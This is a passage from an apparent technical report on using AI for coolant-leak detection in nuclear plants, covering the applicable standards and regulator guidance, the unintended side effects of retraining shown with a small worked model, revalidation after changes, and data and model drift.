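ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. For the first, engineers can meet existing safety standards. For the second, they can't fully meet them but can use other methods to reduce the risk enough. For the third, no adequate methods are known. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this approach into requirements. Adelard's March 2026 survey of key standards includes TR 5469 but not TS 22440, so an owner at that time had no established version of the successor to work from.

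CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider the nuclear software standards a useful starting point. They recommend a gap analysis, in which the owner lists the standards that apply to a system, identifies the parts that don't fit AI, and finds another way to manage each remaining risk. For instance, a standard may require a test of every specified function. An AI that recognises leaks has no written rule for each leak, so the owner could cover that gap by testing the AI on faults left out of its training and limiting its output.

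The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. A leak monitor at a power plant would probably count. Its provider would need a risk management process, suitable data, human oversight and a documented assessment, which the provider can carry out itself for this type of system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

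The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves a gap in both IEC 61508 and the AI Act, because an owner could satisfy it with a careful hazard analysis that missed the leak in the seal cooler. Neither document specifies how many missing faults are acceptable or how to estimate how many are missing. Representative data don't close this gap, because they contain almost no leaks.

### Whether AI should have a safety function at all

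The main argument against using AI here is the lack of evidence. ONR reports that research hasn't yet found a suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. Nuclear engineering standards also favour the simplest technology that can do the job, because engineers can understand how it fails, so an owner who chooses an AI over a simple level switch has to justify the extra complexity.

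Refusing AI also does harm if the AI would prevent more accidents than it causes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a robot that replaces people working in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. The risk that the AI damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. ONR also sees signs that good system design could make AI acceptable in some applications, even though the evidence about the AI itself is weak.

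UK law requires owners to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking any safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adelard can imagine AI in a safety-critical role on this basis, with restrictions such as effective human supervision and a preference for models that people can understand. It also points out that such restrictions may remove AI's advantage over conventional equipment.

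It is hard for AI to outperform conventional equipment at detecting coolant leaks. Comparing two flows is enough to reveal the leak in the seal cooler. The owner would have to show that an AI finds leaks that such simple checks miss, or finds them sooner. An AI display that combines dozens of readings could plausibly do this. It is much harder to see why the AI should also have sole authority to start emergency cooling.

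### Retraining on one new leak

If the AI misses a leak in the seal cooler after the owner has accepted the system, the owner can add that leak to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining can also change how the model responds to other situations, because it uses the same internal numbers, called weights, for many of them.

A very small model shows how. It has three readings, each measured in standard deviations from normal, and raises an alarm when its score is above 1:

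score = 0.2 × make-up flow + 0.6 × sump level + 0 × coolant temperature

In the new leak, the make-up flow is 2 and the other readings are normal, so the score is 0.4 and the model misses the leak. A common training method changes each weight in proportion to its reading. Only the make-up flow is abnormal, so only its weight changes. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.6 brings the score to 1.2, so the model now detects the leak.

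| Situation | Make-up flow | Sump level | Coolant temperature | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak inside the containment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| New leak in the seal cooler | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary power reduction | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The retrained model also raises an alarm at every ordinary power reduction, because the plant needs extra water then too. If the training data had included both power reductions and the new leak, the model could have learned a weight of 0.3 for temperature. A power reduction would then score 0.6, and the leak would still score 1.2.

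If retraining on a case **x** changes the weights by *c***x**, the score for another case **y** changes by *c* × (**x** · **y**), where the dot means multiplying matching readings and adding the results. Cases with similar readings change most. In a large neural network, retraining on one case also changes the scores for others, but it does so through thousands or millions of weights, so engineers can't predict the side effects by looking at the readings. Retraining the model to stop a false alarm may also make it miss a leak.

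Retraining on the whole original data set plus the new leak reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests and compare the two versions case by case. If each version fails 3 of 30,000 tests, the totals are the same, but the new version may be failing on three leaks that the old one handled. Engineers also need some new tests, because developers may have tuned the model to the old ones by using them many times.

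Repeating every stage after every change would discourage useful updates. ONR recommends assessing the impact of each change to decide how much to revalidate. For a leak controller, the minimum might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Replacing a sensor with the same model | Comparison of its readings with the reference data |
| Retraining on a new leak | All factory tests, fresh hidden tests, left-out-fault tests and a period without authority |
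| Raising the output limit | The analysis of safe outputs, tests of control in a simulator and operator drills |
| Updating the supplier's software | Factory tests on the new version, including response times |
| Moving the AI to another plant | Every stage, starting with the hazard analysis |

The last row matches a recommendation in ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI moves to a new operation. Even plants of the same design can have different pipe routes, sensors and operating habits.

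US plant owners can make some changes without prior NRC approval, but not if a change creates the possibility of a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis hasn't evaluated. That possibility is hard to rule out for a model whose responses nobody can fully predict, although a strict output limit would help. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment.

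The owner should keep the previous version ready to restore. It also makes sense to decide in advance which results would mean returning the AI from limited control to advisory use, since managers may be reluctant to give up a system that has saved money for a year.

### Drift, near misses and events elsewhere

An AI can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represent what the plant measures, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents how the plant behaves. A flow meter that slowly loses accuracy causes data drift. Blocking off worn steam generator tubes changes how the plant removes heat, which could cause model drift.

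A small meter error can hide a small leak. The distance check described earlier could detect a leak of 10.7 gallons a minute with one false warning a day. Suppose the make-up flow meter begins to read low, and the error grows by half a gallon a minute each month. After a year the meter reads 6 gallons a minute too low, and the smallest leak the check can detect has risen to 16.7 gallons a minute. Operators would not notice the error from the warnings, because there would be no more of them than before. Engineers have to calibrate the meter against an independent measurement, and they can repeat the staged leak once a year.

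Automatic retraining on recent data would make this worse, because the model would learn to treat the drifting readings as normal. It could learn to ignore a slow leak in the same way. At Davis-Besse, for example, the signs of corrosion built up gradually, so a model retrained every month on the latest readings might have treated each month's deposits as normal.

Near misses provide more evidence than accidents because they happen more often. The plant can record every time the AI reaches its output limit, an operator overrides it, or the check for unfamiliar inputs raises a warning. An increase in any of these should prompt an investigation, even if the plant stayed within its limits. Engineers also need to record warnings that operators dismissed, since some may have been early signs of a real fault.

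Reports from other plants are especially valuable because they can reveal faults missing from the local list. Engineers should simulate any such fault and test the current AI on it before retraining, because retraining first would lose evidence of how the AI handles unlisted faults. This test is more realistic than leaving a listed fault out of training, because nobody chose the sensors or settings with the new fault in mind. Over several years, the results could give a rough estimate of how often the AI fails on unlisted faults, which tests on listed faults cannot.

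Information from new reports has to reach the people who can use it. The lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach them before the accident at Three Mile Island. An owner could make one person responsible for checking each new report against the fault list, and require a written reason whenever no action is taken.

Changing the plant's equipment or operating limits is often a better response to a new fault report than retraining the AI. After a report of a seal cooler leak at another plant, for example, the owner could install a radiation monitor on its own cooling circuit or lower the limit on extra make-up water. Neither would change how the AI responds to other leaks.
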